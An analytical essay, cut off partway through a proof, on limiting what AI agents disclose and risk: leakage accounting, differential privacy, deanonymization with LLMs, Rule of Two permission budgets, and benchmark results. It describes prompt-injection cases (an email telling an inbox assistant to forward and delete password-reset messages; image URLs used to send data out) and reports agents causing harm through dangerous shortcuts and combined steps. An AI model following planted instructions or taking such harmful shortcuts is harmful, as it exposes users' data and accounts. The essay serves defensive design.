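A limit on withdrawals from an account limits the loss from theft, because ten dollars are worth the same to a thief whatever else the thief has. Information has no such fixed value. A thief can use a password to empty an account only if the thief knows which account it opens. This makes it hard to set a budget for what an agent may disclose, because how much a message should count against the budget depends on what its reader already knows.

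### A secret split in two

Let S now be a secret bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It might record whether a company will announce a takeover tomorrow. An agent that knows S flips a coin to get a random bit R, then computes T = S + R modulo 2, which is 0 if S and R are equal and 1 if they differ.

| S | R | T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
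| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

A reader who sees only R learns nothing about the takeover, because R is a coin flip. T alone is also uninformative. If T is 1, for instance, S is 0 in one of the two remaining rows and 1 in the other. A reader who sees both R and T can add them to recover S exactly.

*Mutual information*, written I(S; X), measures how much seeing X reduces a reader's uncertainty about S on average. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin flip. Here

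I(S; R) = 0, I(S; T) = 0 and I(S; R, T) = 1.

Suppose the agent has a leakage budget of zero, and each message counts only for what it reveals on its own. Both messages count as zero, so the agent can reveal the takeover and stay within its budget. The same method works with any number of parts. With 99 coin flips and one sum, any 99 of the 100 parts reveal nothing, but all 100 together reveal the secret. An encrypted file and its key are an everyday example.

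The ledger can be repaired by charging each message for what it adds to the messages before it. The *chain rule* of information theory guarantees that these charges sum to the total leakage:

I(S; X₁, …, Xₙ) = I(S; X₁) + I(S; X₂ | X₁) + … + I(S; Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given". For the split bit, if the agent sends R first, R uses 0 of the budget and T, given R, uses 1. If the agent sends T first, T uses 0 and R, given T, uses 1. The same message can therefore use none of the budget or all of it, depending on what came before it.

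A type checker can add these charges like any others, but whoever calculates them first needs a record of everything the reader has seen. An agent's owner can log the agent's own messages, but not what other companies' agents have sent or what the reader has found in a library. If one company's agent sends R and another's sends T, each log shows a charge of zero, which is correct given the evidence in that log. A budget for the probability of catastrophe also needs conditional charges of this kind.

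### What a limit on each answer achieves

It would be much simpler to limit each answer separately and keep no record. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, examine how far this works. A user wants the answer to a forbidden question and asks a language model k other questions instead. Let S be the correct answer to the forbidden question, Xⱼ the model's j-th reply, and ℓ the most that any single reply may leak about S. The bound is

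total leakage ≤ kℓ + D, where D = I(X₂; X₁ | S) + … + I(Xₖ; X₁, …, Xₖ₋₁ | S).

The term D measures how strongly the replies depend on one another once S is known. To see where it comes from, take two replies and use the chain rule to expand I(S, X₁; X₂) in both possible orders:

I(X₁; X₂) + I(S; X₂ | X₁) = I(S; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | S).

Mutual information is never negative, so dropping I(X₁; X₂) gives

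I(S; X₂ | X₁) ≤ I(S; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | S).

The new reply therefore adds at most what it leaks alone plus a dependence term, D. For the split bit, R and T each leak nothing alone, but to somebody who already knows S, R determines T, so D = 1. The bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals the true leakage and comes entirely from the dependence term.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that D is zero if S determines every reply, or if the replies are independent once S is known. In either case, a limit of ℓ per answer caps the total at kℓ. The split bit breaks this condition because both messages depend on the coin flip R, which is unrelated to the takeover. Real replies often share a common factor in the same way. For example, two reports about the same factory may both depend on a shift pattern that neither mentions. Calculating D would require knowing how all the possible replies depend on one another,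 and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check.

The bound given here uses ordinary mutual information, but the paper uses a measure that counts only growing confidence in forbidden answers. If a reader's belief in a forbidden answer rises from p to p′, the leakage is p′ log₂(p′/p). A rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2.9 bits, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as only 0.03, although both are ninefold. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but the bound can fail with this measure.

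Suppose the forbidden answer is true with probability 1/4. If it is true, the model replies "yes" to one question and "no" to the next. If it is false, the model gives the same reply to both, "yes" or "no" with equal probability. By the paper's measure, each reply alone leaks 0.17 bits and the pair leaks 0.5. The paper's dependence term covers only the case where the forbidden answer is true. The replies never vary in that case, so the term is zero and the bound is 0.34 bits, below the 0.5 bits the pair leaks. With ordinary mutual information, the dependence term also covers the case where the answer is false, and the bound holds.

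Limiting leakage also makes the model less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter that passes on the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns an empty one. If the worst possible reply would leak L bits, the filter meets a limit of ℓ bits per question by setting t = ℓ/L. Empty replies are useless, so the model's average usefulness falls to t times what it was. With L = 2 and ℓ = 0.1, users get a real reply 5% of the time. Spreading a total allowance of one bit over 100 questions gives ℓ = 0.01, and users get a real reply once in 200 attempts, even if D is zero.

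More sophisticated filters also limit what an honest user can learn. Under any filter that respects ℓ, the user can learn at most the sum of three quantities: ℓ itself, the uncertainty about the user's own question that would remain after learning the forbidden answer, and any support the reply gives to permitted answers. A locksmith who asks how to open a certain lock has the same question as a burglar, so the second quantity is zero. Unless the reply supports some permitted answer, the locksmith can learn no more than the burglar is allowed to learn. The paper's experiments confirm that, in practice, harmless-looking replies can add up to a forbidden answer.

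### When leakage adds and harm does not

Even a perfect record of how much information has leaked doesn't measure the harm. Suppose gold worth 100,000 dollars is in one of two vaults, and the guard is away on one of two nights. Both vaults are equally likely, as are both nights, and knowing the vault doesn't help predict the night. A burglar will break in only if sure of both, because a wrong guess means prison.

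Learning which vault to rob gives the burglar one bit of information, and learning which night gives another. The leakage is additive, so counting only the new information in each message gives the same total of two bits. The harm is not additive, because either fact alone leads to no loss, while both together lead to a loss of 100,000 dollars. Access rights can also be dangerous only in combination.

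A cap of one bit would protect the gold, as with other threshold harms, but only if the burglar can't get the other fact elsewhere. The cap also helps only because the example leaves out every other use for a bit. Bits measure how uncertain a reader was, which is a poor guide to what the reader can do afterwards. Disclosing whether a witness is hiding at a certain address reveals at most one bit and can get the witness killed, while a list of 100 coin flips contains 100 bits and harms nobody.

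### Where losses do add

Long before AI agents, statisticians who publish data about people found that tables that are harmless separately can reveal private information together. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, blurs details such as age and postcode until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an invented example with two hospitals in one city. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and knows that she went to both. In one hospital's table, she could be any of four patients, who have three different conditions among them. In the other, she could be any of six, who have four. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis, although each table met its own k-anonymity standard. The same kind of attack worked on two real census databases.

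*Differential privacy* is a standard that does withstand combination. It applies to a procedure that answers queries about a database with some randomness. Take any two databases b and b′ that differ by one person's record. For every set A of possible answers, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[answer from b is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from b′ is in A].

The number ε is the amount of the privacy budget that the query uses. A hospital can meet this condition for a count of patients over 40 by adding random noise to the count, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Reed and Pierce (2010), in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, explain how this protects the patient. With ε = 0.1, taking part raises the probability of any consequence by a factor of at most about 1.1. If a patient would have a 5% risk of losing health insurance without taking part, taking part can raise that risk to at most about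 5.5%.

Charges for successive queries add up. If x₁ and x₂ are the results of two queries, then

Pr[x₁, x₂ | b] = Pr[x₁ | b] × Pr[x₂ | x₁, b]
≤ e^ε Pr[x₁ | b′] × e^ε Pr[x₂ | x₁, b′]
= e^(2ε) Pr[x₁, x₂ | b′].

The middle line relies on the later query's limit holding whatever the earlier results were. This makes ε a cap on the conditional charge, so the hospital can set ε in advance without knowing what the reader has seen. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) makes this explicit by including the observer's outside knowledge in the guarantee. Even if an observer knows every record except Alice's, the answer reveals only a limited amount about whether hers is there.

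A type checker can total the charges because they add. Reed and Pierce designed a programming language, later known as Fuzz, in which types track how strongly a result depends on each input. A function is *c-sensitive* if a change in its input changes its output by at most c times as much. Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most one, so counting is 1-sensitive. The type checker adds up a program's uses of the database, so a program whose type allows n uses has a total charge of at most nε.

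One of Reed and Pierce's programs looks for clusters among points on a map. Each round asks for three kinds of noisy totals, so the program's type shows that one round uses 3ε of the database's "privacy budget" and two rounds use 6ε. Once the budget runs out, nobody may query the database again, and Reed and Pierce write that its owner must destroy it. The idea that queries use up data led them to base their types on linear logic.

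Such languages have been slow to spread. *Solo* (2021) notes that no successor to Fuzz based on linear types had reached a mainstream language, and uses Haskell's existing types instead. *Duet* (2019) explains that a popular looser form of differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ to the limit, is hard to express in Fuzz's types.

Differential privacy also has a known bounding function. If all the queries together have a total privacy loss of E, and some consequence would have probability p without the patient's record, then its probability with the record is at most p × e^E. For p = 5%, that limit is 5.5% when E is 0.1 and 13.6% when E is 1. When E is 3, the limit is just over 100%, so it provides no protection. The function isn't linear, but whoever sets the budget can use it to see how much protection the budget provides.

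Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what one person's record adds. If a study finds that smokers have more heart attacks, an insurer may charge a smoker more even if that smoker wasn't in the study. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes how such general knowledge complicates statements about what an observer can learn.

### Why open questions have no comparable charge

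Most of what people ask AI agents for is either general knowledge or a fact about one particular thing. Differential privacy doesn't limit the harm from general knowledge, and it makes answers about particular facts useless. Reed and Pierce compare the count of patients over 40 with the count of patients over 40 named John Doe, which both need the same amount of noise. An error of about 100 hardly matters when thousands of patients are over 40, but it makes the second count useless, because that count can only be zero or one. Multiplying the answer by 1,000 doesn't help, because the noise then has to be 1,000 times larger too.

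The hospital can publish the larger count safely because the total is useful, while the harm would come from exposing a single record. Adding noise can hide the record and leave the total readable. In an answer about how to open a certain lock, the same sentence is both useful and harmful, so noise can't hide the harmful part without also hiding the useful part.

A worst-case charge also has to allow for anything a reader might already know. Any ten-digit number could be the sum of somebody's secret and a random key, and a reader who holds the key could recover the secret. The only charge that is safe for every reader is therefore the number's full content, about 33 bits, so an agent with a budget of a few bits could tell people almost nothing. Glukhov and colleagues avoid this by guaranteeing their limit only for a stated collection of prior beliefs. If a reader has learned something from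 another model, their beliefs may fall outside that collection.

### Cheap combination

Scattered information used to be fairly safe because gathering it took a lot of work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection remains for people who write online under pseudonyms. They studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own profiles on LinkedIn, a networking site where people use their real names. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, and the researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

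The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, a *recall* of 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right, which is its *precision*. Each search cost between 1 and 4 dollars. At 67% recall, 100 dollars would yield about 17 correct names even if every search cost 4 dollars.

The researchers also tried to match known people to pseudonymous accounts. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, their system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the one belonging to the same person. It shortlisted 100 accounts with similar summaries, and language models then picked the most likely match and rated their confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the matches it kept were correct, the system found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

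Another experiment shows how small remarks accumulate. Lermen and colleagues split the film comments of each of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from a general film forum and one from smaller specialist forums. The system had to match each user's two profiles using film reviews reconstructed from the comments.

| Films mentioned in both profiles | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
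|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Recall at 90% precision rises roughly in proportion to the number of films mentioned. At 3.1% per film, five to nine films would give 15.5% to 28%, and the measured figure is 23.2%. The table is therefore good evidence that the identifying information in remarks accumulates, but not that remarks reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. People who mention many films may also write about them in more detail, which could also raise recall. For the user, though, the harm comes all at once, when somebody links the accounts, and the remark that completes the match may look no different from the rest.

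These users may have been easier to find than most, because people who link to their real names aren't trying to hide. One test avoided that problem by using interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted for privacy before publishing. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and by the researchers' own judgement it named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because the work breaks down into summarising, searching and ranking, which all look harmless.

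AI agents can also combine their own outputs, on a much larger scale. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished in 24 days and wrote about 43.1 million lines in Lean. They also had to resolve 34 significant departures from the published arguments. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that the result contains 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other declarations. Dozens of agents at Anthropic had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. They proved 30,300 smaller theorems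 along the way, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

Hardly any of these pieces would interest anyone alone, and a reviewer who saw them one at a time could not easily tell what they were for. Both projects were easier because the goal was known in advance and Lean could check whether each piece was correct. Someone assembling a dangerous capability from scattered answers may lack such a check, but fitting together a very large number of parts is no longer much of an obstacle.

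These proofs convey zero bits of information, because the classification follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, and mutual information is calculated as if readers had already drawn every conclusion from what they know. Real readers haven't, so an agent can do harm by drawing conclusions for them. In the encryption system RSA, the public key determines the private key, but working out the private key from the public one takes enormous computation. If an agent did that work and published the private key, the leakage would be zero bits, but anybody could read the messages that the key protects. Conditional charges don't fix this, because they count the information the agent gives its readers and leave out the work it saves them.

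## Access rights that are dangerous only in combination

An agent's access rights can be dangerous together even when each is harmless alone. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker might have written, and a way to send information out.

The theft works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text and can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from instructions in a web page or an email. Suppose an assistant manages somebody's inbox, and an attacker emails it a request to forward all password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. The assistant reads the request, finds the messages and forwards them. Willison coined the term *prompt injection* for such attacks. Removing any one of the three access rights prevents the theft,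 because the attacker needs untrusted text to plant the request, private data to steal and a way to send the data out.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one case, a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub gave an agent all three kinds of access. The agent could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that could expose that code. The companies fixed most of these cases quickly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. But people who connect tools to an agent themselves can recreate the combination, and no single company can stop them.

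Filters that try to recognise planted instructions are not a dependable alternative. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison describes how a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences, adapting its attacks to each. The team got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

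### A limit of two out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts the combination instead. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes things or communicates externally.

A session ends when the agent starts again with an empty memory. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

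An email assistant can comply in three ways. It can read everything but send only to trusted recipients or after the owner has approved the draft (AB). It can read and send freely in a test environment with no real inbox (AC). Or it can use the real inbox and send freely, but read only messages from trusted senders (BC).

The Rule of Two is an additive budget in which each property counts as 1 and the cap is 2. An agent with A and C has a total of 2, and adding B would bring it to 3. A language with affine types could enforce the cap by giving each session two tokens and using up one for each property. If every pair of properties is harmless, the harm from combining all three is a threshold harm with a known threshold, and the budget prevents it.

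Willison liked the rule, partly because property C includes changing things as well as sending data, so the rule covers more than data theft. But Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the pair AC as safe, even though an agent that reads hostile text and can act on the world can do damage without any private data. For example, text on a web page might cause a research agent to post scam advertisements on every forum it visits. Meta has since relabelled the diagram and presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions, such as giving each agent as few rights as possible.

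Willison regretted that an exception for AC would spoil the rule's simplicity, but the rule would still be a budget. If A and C each have weight 2, B has weight 1 and the cap is 3, then AC exceeds the cap at 4, while AB and BC total 3 and are allowed. With three permissions, suitable weights exist for any rule in which adding a permission never makes a dangerous combination safe.

| Dangerous combinations | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Cap |
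|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only all three together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AC, and all three | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AC, BC, and all three | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Every pair, and all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other cases differ only in how the permissions are lettered, or include a permission that is dangerous by itself, which can be given a weight above the cap.

### Four permissions that no weights can handle

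With four permissions, this can fail. Suppose a company is deciding what its office agent may do:

- a: read the payroll file
- b: post on the company's public website
- c: enter a new supplier's bank details
- d: approve payments to suppliers

With a and b, the agent could publish everyone's salary. With c and d, it could invent a supplier and pay it. The company accepts a and c together, because the agent can then neither publish nor pay. It also accepts b and d together, because the agent then doesn't know the salaries and can pay only suppliers that somebody else has entered.

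Let w be the cost of each permission and B the cap. Blocking the two dangerous pairs requires

w(a) + w(b) > B and w(c) + w(d) > B,

so the four costs must add up to more than 2B. Allowing the two safe pairs requires

w(a) + w(c) ≤ B and w(b) + w(d) ≤ B,

so the same four costs must add up to at most 2B. No numbers satisfy both conditions, even if the company may use fractions or negative costs. Any single budget will either allow a dangerous pair or block a safe one. If every permission costs 1, a cap of 1 blocks all the pairs and a cap of 2 allows them all.

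Two budgets solve the problem, one covering a and b and the other covering c and d, each with a cap of 1. The same method works for any list of forbidden combinations. Each combination of k permissions gets its own budget, in which each permission counts as 1 and the cap is k − 1. But a company with ten dangerous pairs like these, where every combination across pairs is safe, needs ten budgets, because by the proof above no single budget can block two of the pairs without also blocking a safe combination. The budgets then only restate the list, so somebody still has to know which combinations belong on it.

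### Working out which combinations are dangerous

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) derives the dangerous combinations from rules about how an agent can gain new capabilities from those it has. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights. Under each rule, an agent that has every capability in a particular set can also get another one. The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything an agent can reach from it by applying the rules until they add nothing new.

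Spera illustrates this with a travel agent that starts with two capabilities, understanding a customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. The request lets it search for flights and hotels and check visa requirements. The search results and the profile together let it find the best price, which leads to bookings and insurance. After five rounds the agent has all twelve capabilities in the example, so anybody who judged it by the two it was given would have missed ten. One of those ten is a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

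The central theorem concerns two agents that are each safe. Let f be a forbidden capability, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂} and cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Neither agent can reach f alone, but they can reach it together. If every rule required only one capability, anything the two could reach together would already be within reach of one of them. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Because AI agents can combine capabilities in this way, certifying each component separately can't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

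A *minimal unsafe set* is a set of permissions that together enable a forbidden outcome, but no longer do if any one is removed. Willison's trifecta is one such set for data theft, and the office agent has two, {a, b} and {c, d}. Spera proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set.

The fast method for computing closures in Spera's paper is enough to decide whether a given set is minimal unsafe. The set is minimal unsafe if its closure contains something forbidden and removing any one member leaves a set whose closure contains nothing forbidden. Checking a set of five capabilities therefore takes only six closures. Spera also claims that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is likely to exist. Because the paper contains one, the claim can be true only if P = NP, which most computer scientists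 doubt.

The main difficulty is that a system can have a huge number of minimal unsafe sets. Suppose a theft needs 20 ingredients, and each ingredient has its own pair of permissions, either of which can supply it. Then 41 rules describe the whole system, but any choice of one permission per ingredient is a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or more than a million. We can check one agent or group without the full list by computing the closure of the capabilities it holds and looking for anything forbidden. This takes time proportional to the size of the rulebook.

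### A false theorem that would rescue the budget

Another of Spera's results, Theorem 8.4, is wrong. The theorem is that capabilities bring diminishing gains: a capability never adds more to a collection than it would add to a smaller part of that collection. The paper's own three-item example contradicts this. If an agent starts with nothing, adding u₁ gives it only u₁. Adding u₂ next gives it two more items, u₂ and f, whereas adding u₂ to nothing would have given it only u₂.

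If the theorem were true, it would largely restore the case for a single budget. Diminishing gains imply that a combination never adds more than the sum of what its members add separately. An auditor could then count each capability separately against the budget, and the total would be an upper bound on everything the agent could reach. In the example that proves Spera's main theorem, the agent can reach more than this total.

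Spera also relies on diminishing gains to argue that picking capabilities one at a time, always taking the one with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose we can pick two of four capabilities. Two of them, u₁ and u₂, each add only themselves, but together they unlock ten more items, for a total of 12. The other two, v₁ and v₂, each add themselves and one more item. The method picks v₁ and v₂ and gets 4 items, a third of the best total. An auditor who used it to decide which capabilities to inspect first would miss the pair that unlocks the most.

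The main theorem doesn't depend on this mistake, but it also doesn't show how often capabilities depend on one another in practice. Spera examined 900 recorded or planned sequences of tool use from two public test collections and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed several earlier capabilities together (47.4% in the first collection and 36.5% in the second). These are ordinary dependencies, such as a booking that needs both a price and a visa check, so the percentages don't measure how many sequences were harmful. In the first collection, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and two people who labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand agreed well with each other. Spera plans to repeat the count on two more collections.

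### Tracking a set instead of a number

Graded types offer an answer to the four-permission problem if each label is the set of permissions a program has used so far. When one step follows another, the type checker takes the union of their sets instead of adding their costs. For the office agent, this might look as follows:

```
readPayroll()       // label: {a}
addSupplier()       // label: {a, c}
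approvePayment()    // error: {a, c, d} contains {c, d}
```

Each time the label grows, the checker compares it with the list of minimal unsafe sets or computes the label's closure. Repeating a step doesn't change the label, so limiting how much the agent does requires an ordinary budget as well. Meta suggests a similar scheme in which each tool comes with a declaration of which of the three properties it involves. Software could then allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval.

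Sets of access rights are harder to work with than numbers. When a program has two branches, a checker that tracks a number can use the larger of the two values, but neither of the sets {a} and {b} contains the other. If the checker takes their union, it will reject a program that either reads the payroll file or posts on the website but never does both. It can avoid this false alarm by tracking both sets separately, but a program with 20 such choices could then have more than a million possible sets.

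Access rights that are dangerous only in combination also make delegation harder. Helpers can divide a sum of money and spend their shares without consulting each other. If rights A and B are dangerous together, however, one helper's use of A means the other may no longer use B. Either the helpers check a shared record before every step, or the parent chooses a safe set of rights for the whole group in advance and gives up some flexibility.

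A union also doesn't record the order of events. Meta would let an agent browse the web freely, then permanently give up outside communication, and only then open internal systems. By the end, the agent has used all three properties, so a checker that takes unions would reject the sequence. It is safe because the agent held nothing private while it could still send data out. If the agent opened the internal systems first and browsed the web afterwards, a web page could contain instructions to send out what it had read. To tell these cases apart, the label has to record which permissions are still active and what the agent has already read.

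An agent's saved notes can undo the protection of a fresh session. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday and copies part of it, including a planted instruction, into a file. On Tuesday it starts a fresh session in which it can read private data and send email, and it opens the file. The agent now reads the instruction again, even though it has no web access that day. The file therefore needs a label too. Meta's design for an internal coding agent does something similar by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it.

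None of this helps with a combination that nobody has listed or derived from a rule. The checker compares names, and somebody has to decide what each name covers. Willison points out that almost anything can be used to send data out. Loading an image from a web address, for instance, can send private data to an attacker who owns the address, because the data can be part of the address. If the definition of "view web pages" leaves out communication, the checker finds only A and B and approves the program. Meta's travel assistant is therefore allowed to visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has put together itself.

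### How often combinations cause the harm

In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents do harm through several steps that each look harmless, such as reading a password file and later sending its contents to another computer. They gave 13 models 716 tasks in simulated software projects and judged each run by the agent's actions and their effects on files, data and permissions. In some tasks, an attacker had hidden instructions in the project. In others, there was no attacker, but the agent could take a dangerous shortcut or overlook a warning in the project's notes.

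Such *compositional harm* occurred in 21.0% of runs on average across models, ranging from 5.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages exclude runs in which the model made no progress or refused even though a safe way existed. With all models pooled, 73.8% of the remaining runs were harmful in some way and 21.3% involved compositional harm, so a single step was enough to cause harm in most harmful runs. The models are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better.

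The proportion depends strongly on the kind of task.

| What the task tests | Harmful runs | Runs with compositional harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 82.2% | 32.9% |
| Outbound network connections | 79.2% | 30.8% |
| Leaking information | 80.0% | 28.1% |
| Destroying data | 77.9% | 14.0% |
| Destroying files | 69.4% | 8.1% |

Combinations matter most for access and information, while a single command can destroy files. A language model made many of the judgements about which harms came from a combination, with some automatic checks. Human auditors agreed with 97.2% of a sample of the outcome labels that relied on this model, but those labels record whether a run was harmful and how it ended, not whether the harm came from a combination.

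A set of permissions would not have caught most of these sequences unless it was very detailed. Every task in SABER gives the agent a shell, a program that can run almost any command. If "may use the shell" is one permission, the label is the same whether the agent has only read a password file or has also sent it. To distinguish the two, the designer would have to classify individual commands and the files and addresses they touch.

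Adding up separate dangers can also give a total that is too high. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps. They ran each task without any added trouble, then with each of up to four hazards separately, and finally with all of them together. In one task, a user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has chosen. The hazards can then look like this:

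- A contact emails to say that the agent should use a different password (*authority*).
- A message made to look like the app's own asks for the new password in reply (*injection*).
- A friend asks for the new password by text message, though the task gives the agent no reason to send texts (*boundary*).
- The app reports an error without saying whether the password has changed (*fault*).

Without hazards, the average model completed 69.5% of the tasks. Separately, the authority hazard lowered this by 31.8 percentage points, boundary by 15.9, fault by 12.9 and injection by 6.7, a total of 67.3 points. With all the hazards present together, the loss was only 38.2 points, partly because a task can fail only once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, the separate losses add up to 125.5 points, more than the 92.5% of tasks it completed without hazards. The hazards also tended to cause failures on the same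 tasks. If their effects had been independent, the average model would have completed 21.4% of the tasks with all of them present, but it completed 31.3%.

By this measure the damage is subadditive, so a budget that adds up the separate losses would be safe but would rule out some acceptable situations. Some models did better with more hazards. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.4% of the tasks with the authority hazard alone and 45.8% with all the hazards, and Claude Fable 5.1 went from 45.6% to 56.0%. Several suspicious messages at once may have made these models more careful, though Lia and Dipta didn't test this.

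In the same experiment, 18.9% of the kinds of failure that the researchers recorded in runs with all the hazards appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. That figure is an upper limit on true interactions, because the researchers couldn't always observe what had gone wrong, and some of these failures may have been missing from the single-hazard runs by chance. Even so, someone who tested the hazards only one at a time could overestimate the total loss and still miss some of the ways an agent can fail.

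The results also bear on how to label permissions. In Meta's BC design, an email assistant can read messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, without counting as processing untrustworthy input. Lia and Dipta's agents acted on the authority hazard in 47.8% of runs when it came from a friend, but followed injected text in 11.1% of runs where that was the only hazard. A friend may mean no harm, but a request to send a refund to someone else's account can still cost the user money. If friends' messages are labeled as trusted, the agent passes the check and can act on such a request.

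## Probability of catastrophe as the thing budgeted

Dollars and permissions are stand-ins for the harm an agent might do. A budget could instead ration the risk of harm directly. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on forecasting, proposes this in its Delegation Risk Framework. The framework's overview, *Delegation Risk*, multiplies the probability of each possible failure by the damage it would do and adds up the results. It illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a research assistant with three AI components.

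| Component | Failure | Probability | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Misrepresents a paper | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summarizer | Leaks private data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

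The total is 1,770 dollars, within a monthly budget of 2,000. Adding these numbers is correct even if the failures are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. But the damages themselves must add, and they didn't for the clinic's power supply and generator.

A cap on average damage also limits the chance of a catastrophe. If the average loss is at most 2,000 dollars a month, the chance of losing a million or more in a month is at most 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2%. If the chance were any higher, those losses alone would push the average above 2,000 dollars.

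The Delegation Risk Framework's survey of linear types leaves the accuracy of the estimates to run-time checks. Arithmetic in the framework's overview shows how easily a risk estimate can go wrong. The overview adds a verifier that stops 99% of malicious deployments, which cuts the entry for them from $100 to $1, and gives a new total of $671. The total should be $1,671, because the sum omits the $1,000 for buggy code and nothing in the example suggests that the verifier catches bugs.

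*Entanglements*, another page of the framework, warns against a subtler error, treating related failures as independent. Suppose a system has three safety checks that each stop 90% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But checks that rely on the same AI model or training data may miss the same attacks. In the page's illustration, whose numbers are also invented, 5% of attacks get through, 50 times the perceived risk. Without knowing how the misses are related, one can say only that at most 10% of attacks get through, because each check alone stops the rest.

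This mistake comes from multiplying probabilities, but it can still ruin a budget that adds them. If the budget caps total risk at 1% and counts each action as 0.1%, an agent may take ten actions. If each action really carries a 5% risk and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%.

### Why the charges can be added

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) makes the strongest case for adding up risks. It considers an agent that creates helpers, which may create helpers of their own. They all start in a sandbox, an enclosed environment from which they can't cause the catastrophe in question. Before doing anything that could cause it, such as deploying code, an agent must ask a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper refuses if too little remains in a shared risk budget, and otherwise deducts a charge from the budget and then allows the action.

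Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes a catastrophe. Let Fᵢ₋₁ be the full history before that action, including whatever led an agent to choose it. The gatekeeper sets a conditional charge aᵢ, and two conditions must hold:

P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) ≤ aᵢ for every action, and a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ in every run.

Wang proves that the chance of any catastrophe is then at most δ. The proof takes three steps.

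1. The chance that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, P(H₁) + … + P(Hₙ). The sum counts any overlap more than once, so it can only be too high.
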